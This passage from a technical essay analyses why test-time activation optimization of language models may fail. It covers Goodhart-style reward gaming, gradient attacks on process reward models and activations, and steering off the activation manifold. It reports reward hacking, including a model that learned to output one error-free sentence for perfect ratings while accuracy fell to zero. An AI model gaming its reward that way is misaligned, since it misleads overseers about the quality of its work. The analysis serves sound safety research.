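The proof treats the distribution ρ as a cloud of particles, each representing one possible answer. It derives the steepest path by which the cloud could improve the training objective. The part of the objective that keeps ρ from concentrating on a few answers becomes diffusion, the spreading that random noise produces. The Fokker–Planck equation, a classical result, then converts the cloud's movement into a rule for a single particle, which is the noisy descent above. If the cloud ends at the best ρ, each particle's final position is a random draw from that ρ.

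Much of what is known about training would then carry over. If the reward model overrates one answer by an amount δ, both procedures multiply that answer's odds against a fairly rated one by exp(λδ), which is 7.4 when λδ is 2. Gradient steps would therefore exploit the same blind spots that trained models do. The exponential form also meets the conditions of the one-turn theorem, with λ as the pressure, so the theorem would apply whenever true quality has a single peak.

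The theorem treats text as points in a continuous space, adds noise throughout and allows unlimited time, but ∇-Reasoner, as Wang and colleagues ran it, takes 20 steps on the logits with no added noise. As a result, a draft moves toward a nearby minimum of the loss and never becomes a fair sample from ρ. LatentSeek, GradCuit and LTPO are even further from the theorem because their scores don't penalize unlikely text. Only the number and size of their steps limit how strongly they optimize the score.

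Training can also game the score through general habits. Because the same weights serve every prompt, a trained model can learn to pad its answers, for example, and raise its ratings on all of them. Optimizing a single draft can exploit only the flaws in the score that are reachable from that draft.

Wang and colleagues report two results that help in judging whether ∇-Reasoner games its reward model. With instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, about 71% of the new continuations that followed gradient steps beat the previous rating, compared with about 34% when the program only resampled. The steps are clearly good at raising ratings, but accuracy was only slightly higher than with best-of-eight sampling. Gaming may not explain all of that difference, because some of the higher ratings must have gone to answers that were already right. Wang and colleagues also replaced the reward model with one twice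 the size, which added 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.3 on AMC, another mathematics benchmark. If errors in the ratings were the main limit, a better reward model should have helped more. But the two reward models belong to the same family and may share their errors.

### What a perfect judge would add

LatentSeek includes the most direct test of a flawed score, because Li and colleagues compared the model's grades with the known answers. For every solution the loop produced on GSM8K with JSON output, they counted a grade above −0.2 as approval. Averaged over five models, the grade was right 82.7% of the time.

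That average combines two kinds of error with different consequences. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its judge correctly classifies 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The judge approves 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and the loop stops, leaving the 6 wrong answers in place. The judge rejects 24 wrong answers and 14 right ones, and the loop goes on to alter all 38, including the 14 that were already right. Li and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two errors.

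High grading accuracy can also mean little when most answers are right to begin with. For Qwen2.5-14B, the grades were right 89.8% of the time, but the unaltered model solved 91.8% of these questions, and the loop averaged 0.14 updates per question. A judge that approved every solution would therefore have been right between 81% and 93% of the time.

Repeated attempts make false approvals a more serious problem. If a judge approves one wrong answer in five, a single attempt at a question the model cannot solve has a 20% chance of ending in an approved mistake. After the first answer and ten revisions, the chance would be 91% if the judge's errors were independent. They probably are not, because a judge may reject the same mistake every time. Still, this is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it most affects the questions that the model handles worst.

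To measure how much the flawed grade reduces accuracy, Li and colleagues replaced it with a perfect one, which is 0 if the final answer matches the answer key and −1 otherwise. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.67 points over self-grading, with gains of 10.0 points on GSM8K, 17.7 on MATH-500 and 4.4 on AIME 2024. These gains don't necessarily measure the accuracy lost by optimizing a proxy.

That reading overstates the loss, because perfect grading also stops the loop at the first correct guess. With a perfect grader, a model that guesses right one time in five would find a correct answer within eleven independent tries 91% of the time, even if its updates didn't help.

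Li and colleagues also showed how much stopping matters by grading every answer −1, so that the loop always ran to its cap. On GSM8K with JSON output, this version averaged 63.0%, compared with 61.6% for the unaltered models and 77.2% for self-grading. A perfect judge also gives −1 to every wrong answer, so under the same settings the two versions should make identical updates until a right answer appears. The perfect judge then stops the loop, while the constant grade lets it continue. The perfect judge averaged 90.2% on GSM8K over both answer formats. Nearly all of its advantage must come from recognizing a right answer, and Li and colleagues call the search under this grade "close to blind exploration". A better judge would close some of the 10.67-point gap, but the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to gaming, because the perfect judge has access to the correct answers and self-grading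 does not.

The same caution applies to the paper's most striking result. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 82.8% on MATH-500 with up to 256 updates per problem and a perfect judge, which checked the answer against the answer key after each update. That score is 2.7 points below that of o1-preview, a larger OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. But Qwen used an average of 61.8 updates per problem, while o1-preview had one attempt and no access to the key.

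One finding counts against a simple Goodhart explanation. When Li and colleagues ran LatentSeek for more rounds using its own grades, accuracy on GSM8K rose quickly, leveled off, and later rose again. They attribute the plateau to errors in the grades and report no stretch in which more updates made the answers worse.

### Confidence that outruns correctness

LTPO is a cleaner test of whether the score is being gamed, because its score is the model's confidence at the placeholder tokens and does not assess the answer. Ye and colleagues report diminishing returns from further steps and suggest that confidence may be becoming a less reliable guide to correctness.

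Diminishing returns alone are weak evidence for this suggestion, though it is plausible. In a random search that keeps its best result, each extra try is less likely to beat all the earlier ones, so gains would shrink even with a perfect score. Showing a Goodhart failure would require evidence that confidence kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving. The highest-scoring vectors also outperform the last ones, which suggests that higher confidence still tends to mean better answers within the range LTPO explores.

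An example in the appendix shows the problem more clearly. The task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, which is 2220. LTPO found vectors that led to this answer, with a confidence score of 4.781, but kept others that led to 120 because they scored 6.375. Checking the digits would have ruled out 120, which contains a 1, but LTPO computed the score before the model generated an answer. If one token held most of the probability at each placeholder and nine others shared the rest equally, the two scores would correspond to about 96% and 99% for the leading token, so a small difference in certainty about the next token would have decided which answer LTPO kept.

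Ye and colleagues also prove that a search can get stuck in such cases. If a set of vectors is a local peak of confidence and almost never leads to a correct answer, a search that follows the confidence gradient from anywhere in the peak's neighborhood will end there. This is true almost by definition, and the proof doesn't show how common such peaks are. The theorem also describes a smooth climb, but LTPO's random probes are large enough to jump out of a neighborhood, so the theorem applies better to a true gradient method than to LTPO.

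### How scores collapse in training

The best support for the narrow version of the account comes from training, where researchers have run the optimization long enough to see it fail. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems without showing it any answers. The main reward was agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. At first this worked as well as training with the correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell. The researchers tried a wide range of settings, and nearly all ended the same way. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

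They argue that such rewards only sharpen the model's output toward the answers it already tends to give. In the idealized case, each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a constant, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the constant is 2, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time rises to 57% after one update, then 73%, then 84%. Sharpening therefore helps on problems where the most common answer is right, but makes errors permanent on the rest.

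They then compared five rewards that a model can compute without outside help, and the failures followed from how the rewards are calculated. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003. This reward favors short answers, and the model's answers became too short. Two other rewards were based on average entropy, or uncertainty, per token. A hundred uncertain tokens followed by a hundred predictable ones have half the average entropy of the first hundred alone, so adding predictable text improves the score, and these models fell into repetition. Majority voting and a score called self-certainty can't be gamed as easily, and the decline with them was slow.

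This pattern is hard to explain with the other accounts. If the damage came only from unfamiliar internal states, there would be no obvious reason for answers to become short when the score is a product of probabilities and repetitive when it is an average.

LTPO's score is closely related to self-certainty. If it averaged over the whole vocabulary instead of the ten or so most likely tokens, the two would differ only by a constant. It also covers a fixed number of placeholders, so making the answer shorter or more repetitive can't raise it directly. On this evidence, LTPO would probably fail gradually and produce wrong answers that look normal, as 120 did.

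### Why one question may not get that far

Collapse in training takes far more optimization than any per-input method applies. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the least stable of the seven models tested by He et al. collapsed after 14 steps. Each step used 32 problems and eight answers to each, for a total of 3,584 answers, whereas LatentSeek generates at most 11 under its usual cap. Majority-vote training also changes the same model that produces the votes, so the model's errors reinforce themselves. LatentSeek's judge runs on frozen weights and takes ordinary text as input, so its blind spots don't change.

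In the closest training equivalent to a single-question loop, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, for 100 rounds, with an entropy reward. Over 25 problems, the model's top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In the other 22, the top answer stayed the same and the model's confidence in it rose. If activation methods behave the same way, raising confidence on one question will usually not change whether the answer is right. That would be a mild Goodhart failure, in which the score improves but accuracy does not.

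He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse in 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. Test-time training on the 40 problems of one competition was also stable, and they recommend it as a safe use of these rewards. These findings are less reassuring for per-input optimization, which optimizes for one question and then discards the result, so gains on other questions don't count. In one run, they trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. They count the run as a success because scores on other competitions still improved. But on the 32 problems themselves, the model's answers moved toward complete agreement, and after 100 steps none of its majority answers was correct.

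### Weights, selection, prompts and activations

Wahi compares reward hacking when optimization acts on a model's weights, on the choice among sampled answers, and on prompts that a system reuses. The same comparison extends to activations, which Wahi does not include.

| Where the pressure acts | What lasts afterwards | What a reviewer can inspect | What limits the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A changed model, used for every input | Numbers with no plain meaning | Training budget, KL penalty |
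| Selection | The answer, and any tuned settings | The candidates and their scores | Number of samples |
| Prompts | Text reused on later inputs | The text, though its effects are hard to predict | Limits on searching, length and edits |
| Activations | The answer | Vectors with no plain meaning | Number and size of steps |

Activation optimization is opaque, like changes to weights, and short-lived, like selection, so a reviewer who finds a bad answer can't examine what changed unless someone stored the vectors. An edited prompt, by contrast, remains available to read. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automatic prompt edit raised the share of explanations that a model judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. Anyone who read the edit could see that it copied vocabulary the judge tended to accept.

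A natural hope is that staying close to the original model keeps gaming in check. Wahi gives a bound of this kind. If the scoring error varies over a range of width M, then optimization can widen the average gap between score and true quality by at most

M √(d/2)

where d is the KL divergence between the new answers and the original ones. A divergence of 0.02 allows at most a tenth of the range. For best-of-n, d is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples. No similar formula links d to the number or length of steps taken on an activation. Several of these methods also have the model always pick the most probable token. The original model then gives one answer with certainty, any different answer makes d infinite, and the bound is useless.

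Even a small shift can be risky. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a score that wrongly favors one of them. Shifting away from that output by a divergence of 0.280 creates no new gap between score and quality, but shifting toward it by only 0.013 does. Gradient steps on a score are also shifts toward what the score favors, because they follow the direction in which it rises fastest.

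Where the scoring errors lie matters more. In another of Wahi's calculated examples, the score overrates two rare outputs. True quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68 under best-of-n before too many samples ruin it, so moderate optimization helps. If the score instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless and appears half the time, true quality falls from the start. Even a tightly limited family of changes, meant to resemble prompt edits, lowers true quality to 0.04 while raising the score to 0.87.

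Methods that rely on a model's own judgment are probably prone to the second arrangement, because a model's most common mistake is likely to be one it also rates highly. On questions with this arrangement, even the first steps of optimization do harm, and stopping early would only limit it.

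## The case that the search finds adversarial perturbations

In the adversarial account, following a gradient is risky in itself, whereas in the Goodhart account the problem is the score. The standard way to find an adversarial example, such as an image with a faint pattern that changes a classifier's label, is to hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of some score with respect to the input, and move the input along it. Per-input optimization does the same thing to an activation. If this procedure reliably finds a network's weak spots when an attacker uses it, it may also find them when someone only wants a better answer.

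### The same update with no attacker

Engineering design offers a precedent. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, looked for good protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials using only a fixed set of past measurements. The usual approach is to train a network f̂ to predict how good a design x is, and then to improve the design by climbing the prediction:

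x ← x + η ∇f̂(x)

Even when nobody is attacking the network, a search can easily find a design that is poor or physically invalid but for which the network predicts a high value.

As a remedy, Trabucco and colleagues run 50 steps of this update from known designs during training, call the results adversarial inputs, and train the network to predict lower values for them. After training, they run the same update for the same number of steps and call the result the optimized design. This method did best on four of seven tasks. Trabucco and colleagues trace the errors to designs unlike the training data, so the precedent also fits an explanation other than the adversarial one.

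A search can also find adversarial perturbations without computing gradients. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes attacks that estimate the gradient by measuring how the score changes after small moves in random directions. LTPO's random probes work on a similar principle.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

Suppose a learned score has a weight of 1 on the one direction that really improves answers. Because of small errors in training, it also has a weight of 0.05 on each of 4,096 other directions that have no effect on quality. Each error is a twentieth of the true weight, but they combine like the sides of a right triangle:

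√4096 × 0.05 = 3.2

The whole gradient then has length √(1² + 3.2²) = 3.35, so a step of length s along it raises the score by about 3.35s. Most of that step points along the errors, so the true objective rises by only s/3.35, or about 0.30s. If the error in each direction stays the same, both increases depend heavily on the number of directions.

| Directions with an error of 0.05 | Combined error | Rise in score | Rise in true objective |
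|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.12s | 0.89s |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.41s | 0.71s |
| 4,096 | 3.2 | 3.35s | 0.30s |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | 6.48s | 0.15s |

A random step of the same length would typically change the score by only about 0.05s in the 4,096-direction case, because most of the small errors cancel. In a step along the gradient, the errors all add up, so the effect is 64 times as large. A tester who tried random changes would conclude that the score was stable.

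Adam, the optimizer in LatentSeek and GradCuit, can make this worse, because its first update moves every coordinate by about the same amount. If the true direction in the example is a single coordinate, Adam's first step raises the score by 3.2s but the true objective by only 0.016s. This is an unfavorable case, and Adam would usually lose much less if the true direction were spread over many coordinates.

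In this example the true objective still goes up, but more slowly than the score. The wasted movement does no harm because, by assumption, the other directions don't affect quality. An adversarial failure also requires the model's own computation to react strongly to movement in those directions.

### How much text one activation can control

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how strongly language models react. The experiments perturbed the activations of the first few tokens of a text, just after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Each perturbation was the product of 300 optimization steps toward a target, a string of randomly chosen tokens that the model would never write by itself. Fort then recorded what share of the target the model produced. The longest controllable target followed a simple law:

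t_max = κ · f · a / n

κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V)

- t_max is the number of output tokens at which the success rate falls to 50%.
- a is the number of input tokens whose activations the perturbation changes.
- f is the fraction of the numbers in each of those activations that it may change.
- n is the number of different texts, each with its own target, for which the same perturbation must work.
- κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one token's activation can fix.
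- d is how many numbers an activation contains, and p is how many bits store each number.
- V is the size of the vocabulary.
- χ, the attack resistance, is how many bits of input it takes to control one bit of output.

The formula for κ comes from counting bits. One activation contains d · p bits, which is 8,192 bits when d = 512 and p = 16. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, which is 15.6 bits when V = 50,000. If χ is 20, fixing one output token takes 20 times as many bits of input, or 312. One token's activation can therefore fix about 26 output tokens. If the perturbation could change only half of the activation's numbers and had to work for two texts at once, it could fix between six and seven.

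Fort tested twelve combinations of a, f and n on the 1.4-billion-weight model from Pythia, a family of open research models, and the results fell close to the predicted line. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect didn't weaken until more than 100 tokens separated the perturbation from the target. Even with 2,000 random tokens between them, one perturbed activation still determined about eight target tokens.

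Fort tested eight models, with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights and activations of 512 to 2,560 numbers. κ ranged from 24 to 128. Fort describes χ as remarkably constant, which is fair for the five Pythia models, where it lies between 15 and 25. But it was 27 for Microsoft's Phi-1.5, 29 for a small model trained on children's stories and 49 for Phi-1. Phi-1's activations are the same length as those of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, but each one controls only a third as many tokens. The number of tokens an activation controls therefore depends on some aspect of how the model was trained, as well as on the activation's length.

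The conference version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), tests no additional models and has the same table of multipliers. It adds a chart comparing the sizes of the input and output spaces across all the successful attacks, and it presents the law as an upper bound on how susceptible models are. This makes sense for an attacker who can only type text, who should do worse than one who can set activations. But "upper bound" is too strong for activation attacks themselves, since a better search than Fort's might control more tokens.

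The law also doesn't give a minimum size for an effective perturbation, and Fort describes no cap on perturbation size. In one example, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in a single activation made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle", and one of those numbers moved by more than 8. The optimizer settings allowed a number to move by up to about 30 over a full run, whereas GradCuit's ten updates move a number by about 0.01 at most. The two methods work on different layers, where activations may differ in scale, but a several-thousandfold gap between these maximums is hard to dismiss. Fort's perturbations are adversarial in that they precisely control the output. They may also push activations far from any the model normally produces, so the off-distribution account may partly apply to them too.

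### What happens when the perturbation must pass through words

LatentSeek's altered vectors reach the model's layers only as tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000.

Fort measured how much control is lost by choosing input tokens instead of activations. On the smallest Pythia model, forcing one output token took about eight chosen input tokens, so each input token controlled about 0.12 output tokens. One activation in the same model controlled 24.2 output tokens, about 200 times as many. Based on their bit counts, the gap should be about 500 times, so tokens gave more control per bit. They needed 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with 22 for activations. Fort finds this unsurprising, since the model learned from tokens and not from arbitrary vectors. The token search chose one token at a time without revisiting earlier choices, so a more thorough search might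 narrow the 200-fold gap.

If the figure of 0.12 carried over to larger models, a 40-token opening could determine about five tokens later in the answer, enough for a short number. But LatentSeek can't optimize the opening to produce a particular number, because each vector's gradient comes only from its own token. With so little control over later tokens and no way to target them, LatentSeek should be much less prone to adversarial failures than one would expect of a gradient-based method.

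The changes to the activations also show up in the text, because LatentSeek decodes them into words. Li and colleagues show a solution to a problem about two trains that begins "Let find this, let'll more understand it" and still reaches the right answer, 230, which the unaltered model had missed. For most of the models they tested, accuracy declined once LatentSeek altered more than about the first fifth of the answer. They warn that too many incoherent tokens can make the model's grading of its own answer unreliable.

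GradCuit avoids the conversion to tokens, which Yu and colleagues call an "information bottleneck". But the path that lets gradients from the whole answer reach the vectors also lets a perturbation affect the whole answer. In one of their examples, LatentSeek changed one wrong answer to another and wrote "that that" in the process, while GradCuit reached the right answer in clean prose. Yu and colleagues count the clean prose as an advantage, which it is for the user, but it also removes a warning sign for anyone checking whether an answer has been distorted.

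In theory, GradCuit alters enough activations to control every token of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B has activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With these sizes and χ = 20, Fort's law predicts that each altered activation can control 193 output tokens. GradCuit alters about 13 activations, one for each token of its fixed sentence, so it could control roughly 2,500 output tokens, which is more than the 2,048-token limit on answers.

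This estimate extrapolates to a larger model than any Fort tested, and to a different layer. Fort ran only exploratory tests beyond the embedding layer. A perturbation introduced halfway up the network has fewer layers left to amplify it, though Yu and colleagues got their best results with placements between a quarter and halfway up, so changes at that depth still have plenty of influence. The estimate also assumes that all 16 bits of every number are available. GradCuit stores its vectors in a coarse 16-bit format in which values near 1.5 are 0.0078 apart. If a number there can move by only 0.01, it can reach three values, which is less than 2 bits.

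LTPO's vectors, like Fort's, enter at the bottom of the network, so they can act through every layer. But LTPO's search is much weaker. In the linear example, the best of 20 random steps would raise the score by about 0.1s, compared with 3.35s for the gradient. LTPO compensates by taking very large steps, so it is more likely to produce unfamiliar activations than precisely aimed ones.

### Process reward models under gradient attack

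LatentSeek and GradCuit use only the judge's verdict, not its gradient. GradCuit's judge sees only the question and the final answer, so persuasive reasoning can't affect its verdict. RE-Control and ∇-Reasoner are more exposed to adversarial perturbations because they follow the gradient of a learned scorer, as in the linear example.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how far a gradient search can inflate such scores. They studied process reward models, which rate each step of a solution rather than only the result. They searched for tokens that would raise the average rating when added to flawed solutions to eight competition problems. They then tried the same tokens on flawed solutions to eight new problems. The table shows results for 100 added tokens.

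| Reward model | Rating before | Rating after | New problems, before | New problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

A single vector that didn't have to correspond to any token also raised Skywork-1.5B's ratings substantially. When the search had to use real tokens, one token raised the rating only to 0.289, while 50 raised it to 0.576. Restricting the search to real tokens protects a scorer too, but less as the number of tokens grows.

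The successful tokens were mostly mathematical connectors, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. They worked on new problems, and the rating stayed high when Tiwari and colleagues perturbed them slightly. This looks more like a broad bias toward text that sounds like reasoning than a narrow weakness that only an exact direction can reach. Such a bias would fit the Goodhart account at least as well as the adversarial one.

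Skywork-7B's ratings barely moved, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger models may be harder to exploit. This is only a hint, because it rests on one larger model from the family and eight problems. They attribute the Qwen model's resistance to its scoring rule, which rates a solution by its lowest-rated step, so a gain on one step does not help if another gets worse. But the search was meant to raise the Qwen model's ratings and ended well below where it started, so the search itself plainly failed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* argues that many defenses look robust only until someone optimizes against them properly.

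∇-Reasoner has some protection that these tests remove, because a string of 100 optimized tokens could enter its answer only one token at a time, and each token would have to lead to a higher-rated continuation. RE-Control has no comparable check on its altered hidden state, so Skywork-1.5B's weakness to a single free vector is more worrying for RE-Control. However, RE-Control's scorer is a different kind of network, and Tiwari and colleagues didn't test it.

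A learned judge can also perform poorly when the search doesn't follow its gradient. Li and colleagues replaced LatentSeek's self-grading with a reward model trained for mathematics, using only its ratings. Average accuracy on GSM8K with JSON answers was 61.6% for the unaltered models, 64.8% with the reward model, and 77.2% with self-grading. One model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 65.2% to 61.2%. Those losses came from ordinary misgrading, not adversarial directions.

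### Does an adversarial failure need an adversary?

This case could be overstated, because an attack has an aim that these loops lack. Fort's search ran for 300 steps toward one exact string of nonsense. LatentSeek and GradCuit usually make one or two updates, and their scores tend to be higher for right answers. The same calculation can also be beneficial. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes "unadversarial examples", which are inputs that a system's designer optimizes so that the network recognizes them better.

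The comparison with designing an object to be easier to recognize is limited, because the designer already knows what the object is. When the loop works on a mathematics problem, the correct answer isn't available, so its updates are only as helpful as its score is accurate.

An untargeted adversarial perturbation moves an input away from its current label without aiming for a particular wrong one. GradCuit's update has the same form, since it only makes the rejected answer less probable. This may help when the judge has rejected a wrong answer, but when the judge has mistakenly rejected a right one, the update is an untargeted attack on that answer, even if nobody intended it. Such an attack is also easier than Fort's task, because it only has to change the answer, while forcing 26 random tokens takes about 400 bits of control over the output.

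The small number of steps is a better defense, but it limits only how far the activation moves. In the linear example, the score rises faster than the true objective by the same ratio on the first step as on the hundredth.

Tiwari and colleagues provide direct evidence that exploiting a reward model doesn't require bad intent. They trained the weights of a small language model on competition problems in the ordinary way, using a process reward model's ratings as the reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the rating rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, which had resisted the gradient attack, the rating reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no error, even the lowest-rated step in the response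 received a perfect rating.

This was training, with many updates to the weights, so it shows that an optimizer can find a scorer's weak spots without being designed to, but not that a few steps on an activation will. Work on repairing reward models provides similar evidence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a second model to corrupt correct steps so that the reward model still accepts them, and trains the reward model to detect the corruption. That method creates an adversary deliberately, whereas Trabucco and colleagues got their difficult cases by running the optimizer they already intended to use.

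The best evidence for the reply comes from the runs in which Li and colleagues graded every answer −1, so LatentSeek kept pushing the model away from its answers, including the right ones. If these gradients were strong adversarial directions, accuracy should have collapsed, but it did not.

| Accuracy on GSM8K, JSON answers | Unaltered | Every answer graded −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 65.2% | 60.2% |
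| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 70.0% |

Three models lost accuracy, but none lost much more than five points. These are net changes, so some right answers could have become wrong while wrong ones became right. For Qwen2.5-14B, at least about 90% of the originally right answers must have stayed right, even if every wrong answer was corrected. The fear of efficient adversarial search therefore looks exaggerated for LatentSeek, probably because the perturbation has to be decoded into words.

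GradCuit has no such bottleneck, and the evidence about it is less direct. In all 15 comparisons with boxed answers, updating the activations of the added sentence gave higher accuracy than leaving them unchanged. In a separate test on MATH-500 with a 3B model, accuracy stayed between 51.4% and 53.8% as Yu and colleagues varied the step size fourfold. Both results are evidence against the idea that a few gradient steps usually ruin an answer. But both are averages over whole benchmarks, which could hide harm in the dangerous case, where the judge mistakenly rejects a right answer.

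A fair test would start with questions that the model already answers correctly, force the judge to reject those answers, and let GradCuit make its usual updates. If many of the answers became wrong after one or two updates, and far fewer did after random steps of the same length, that would be strong evidence against the reply. It would also count against the reply if the damage grew with the length of the activations while the score and the step length stayed the same. If most of the answers stayed correct, as they did with LatentSeek, the search would resemble an attack mostly in form at the pressure these methods now apply.

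## The case that activations leave familiar territory

Unlike the adversarial account, which concerns the direction in which an optimizer moves an activation, the off-distribution account concerns where the activation ends up. On this view, a language model can fail on an activation simply because training never produced anything like it, even if the proxy score is accurate and the direction was not especially harmful.

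Training on real text does little to determine how a layer responds to activations that real text never produces. Suppose a layer reads two numbers, a and b, that are always equal on real text, and is trained to output their sum. The rules a + b and 101a − 99b both give the right answer whenever a and b are equal, so no test on ordinary text could distinguish them. But if an optimizer raises b from 1 to 1.1 and leaves a at 1, the first rule gives 2.1 and the second gives −7.9.

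The example exaggerates the danger, because training usually favors small weights, which makes a rule like the second one unlikely. But an altered vector may pass through many layers, and each layer can add its own error. The account therefore fits GradCuit and LTPO best and hardly applies to SLOT.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

The most formal support for this account comes from *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), which proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. The set of possible prompts is countable, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and the paper calls the rest of that space a hole.

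Their proof considers the gap between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces. This gap is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with probability zero. Since it isn't zero everywhere, an exact match has probability zero for randomly chosen starting weights, and ordinary training doesn't change this. The result covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, the difference between two average activations. An attacker could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

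Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three open models and found none whose activations came close. But the theorem does not establish how far an activation is from those that prompts produce. Even changing an activation by a billionth would almost surely give one that no prompt produces exactly, though the model's answer would be the same.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. An activation with 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 3,900-token prompts than that, so on real hardware some long prompts must share an activation. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that prompting alone can reproduce a steered model's behavior, but a weak reason to expect a steered model to malfunction.

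### How capability falls as steering grows

Xu and colleagues work with a looser idea, the activation manifold, which allows for distance. Besides assuming that activations from ordinary inputs lie near this region, they assume that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how reliably the later layers can process it. Validity never rises with distance from the manifold. If an operator adds m times a steering vector, the average validity follows

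D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

Here m₀ marks where the line of steering meets the manifold, L sets how quickly the line moves away from it, and p sets how steeply validity then falls. Positive and negative values of m have their own m₀, L and p. Capability, which they call utility, depends on steering only through D:

log-odds of utility = β D(m) + b

Suppose m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, β = 6 and b = −3. Without steering, D is 1 and the probability of a valid answer is 95%. At m = 2, D is 0.5 and the probability is 50%. At m = 4, D is 0.2 and the probability is 14%. As m increases, the probability falls slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

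Xu and colleagues fitted this form to measurements on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using steering vectors and weight updates that promoted traits such as psychopathy and power-seeking. The curves fit the utility measurements closely, with R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, between 0.96 and 0.99 in every setting. They then fitted curves to one set of questions and used them to predict utility on another. For steering vectors, R² was at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. For direct weight updates, it was negative in three of 12 cases, meaning the curve predicted worse than a flat line through the average would have.

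Xu and colleagues' model predicts loss of capability well for fixed vectors, but this is only weak evidence that leaving a manifold causes the loss. They never measure distance from the manifold. Each utility curve has up to eight adjustable parameters and could fit almost any smooth hump, and we would expect a hump under any theory in which stronger steering does more damage. They also measure utility narrowly, as the total probability that the language model gives to two prepared answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. Measured utility would fall if steering led the language model to write a third answer that was just as coherent.

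In some cases, utility rose slightly when steering moved activations a short distance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unaltered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. This conflicts with their assumption that validity falls as m moves away from zero in either direction, although their fitted curve allows for it by letting m₀ differ from zero. The rise in utility is mildly encouraging for per-input optimization because it shows that a small move can make a model slightly more capable.

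*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that small moves do so little harm because a model's layers bring disturbed activations back toward regions that produce coherent text. The experiments traced how layers transform simple curves in activation space. They found several separate regions of this kind, called basins, and found that steering moves activations from one basin to another. If this is right, the claim that later layers process unfamiliar vectors unpredictably is too strong for small departures. A larger change could still move an activation into the wrong basin, where the text would be coherent but different.

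Most steering experiments make large changes to activations. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to have the desired effect. GradCuit's updates are probably far smaller, so we may learn little about them from the steep part of Xu and colleagues' curve.

Steering can also be unreliable because the vector moves activations in the wrong direction, even when the later layers process them normally. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering worked more reliably when the example pairs used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that unreliable vectors approximate a curved pattern with a straight line.

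### Keeping the vector's length fixed

If large pushes cause trouble by making activations too long, a program could avoid the trouble by rotating an activation toward the desired direction while keeping its length unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this idea on seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They steered for truthfulness, positive sentiment and low toxicity, and measured the damage by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts ordinary text badly.

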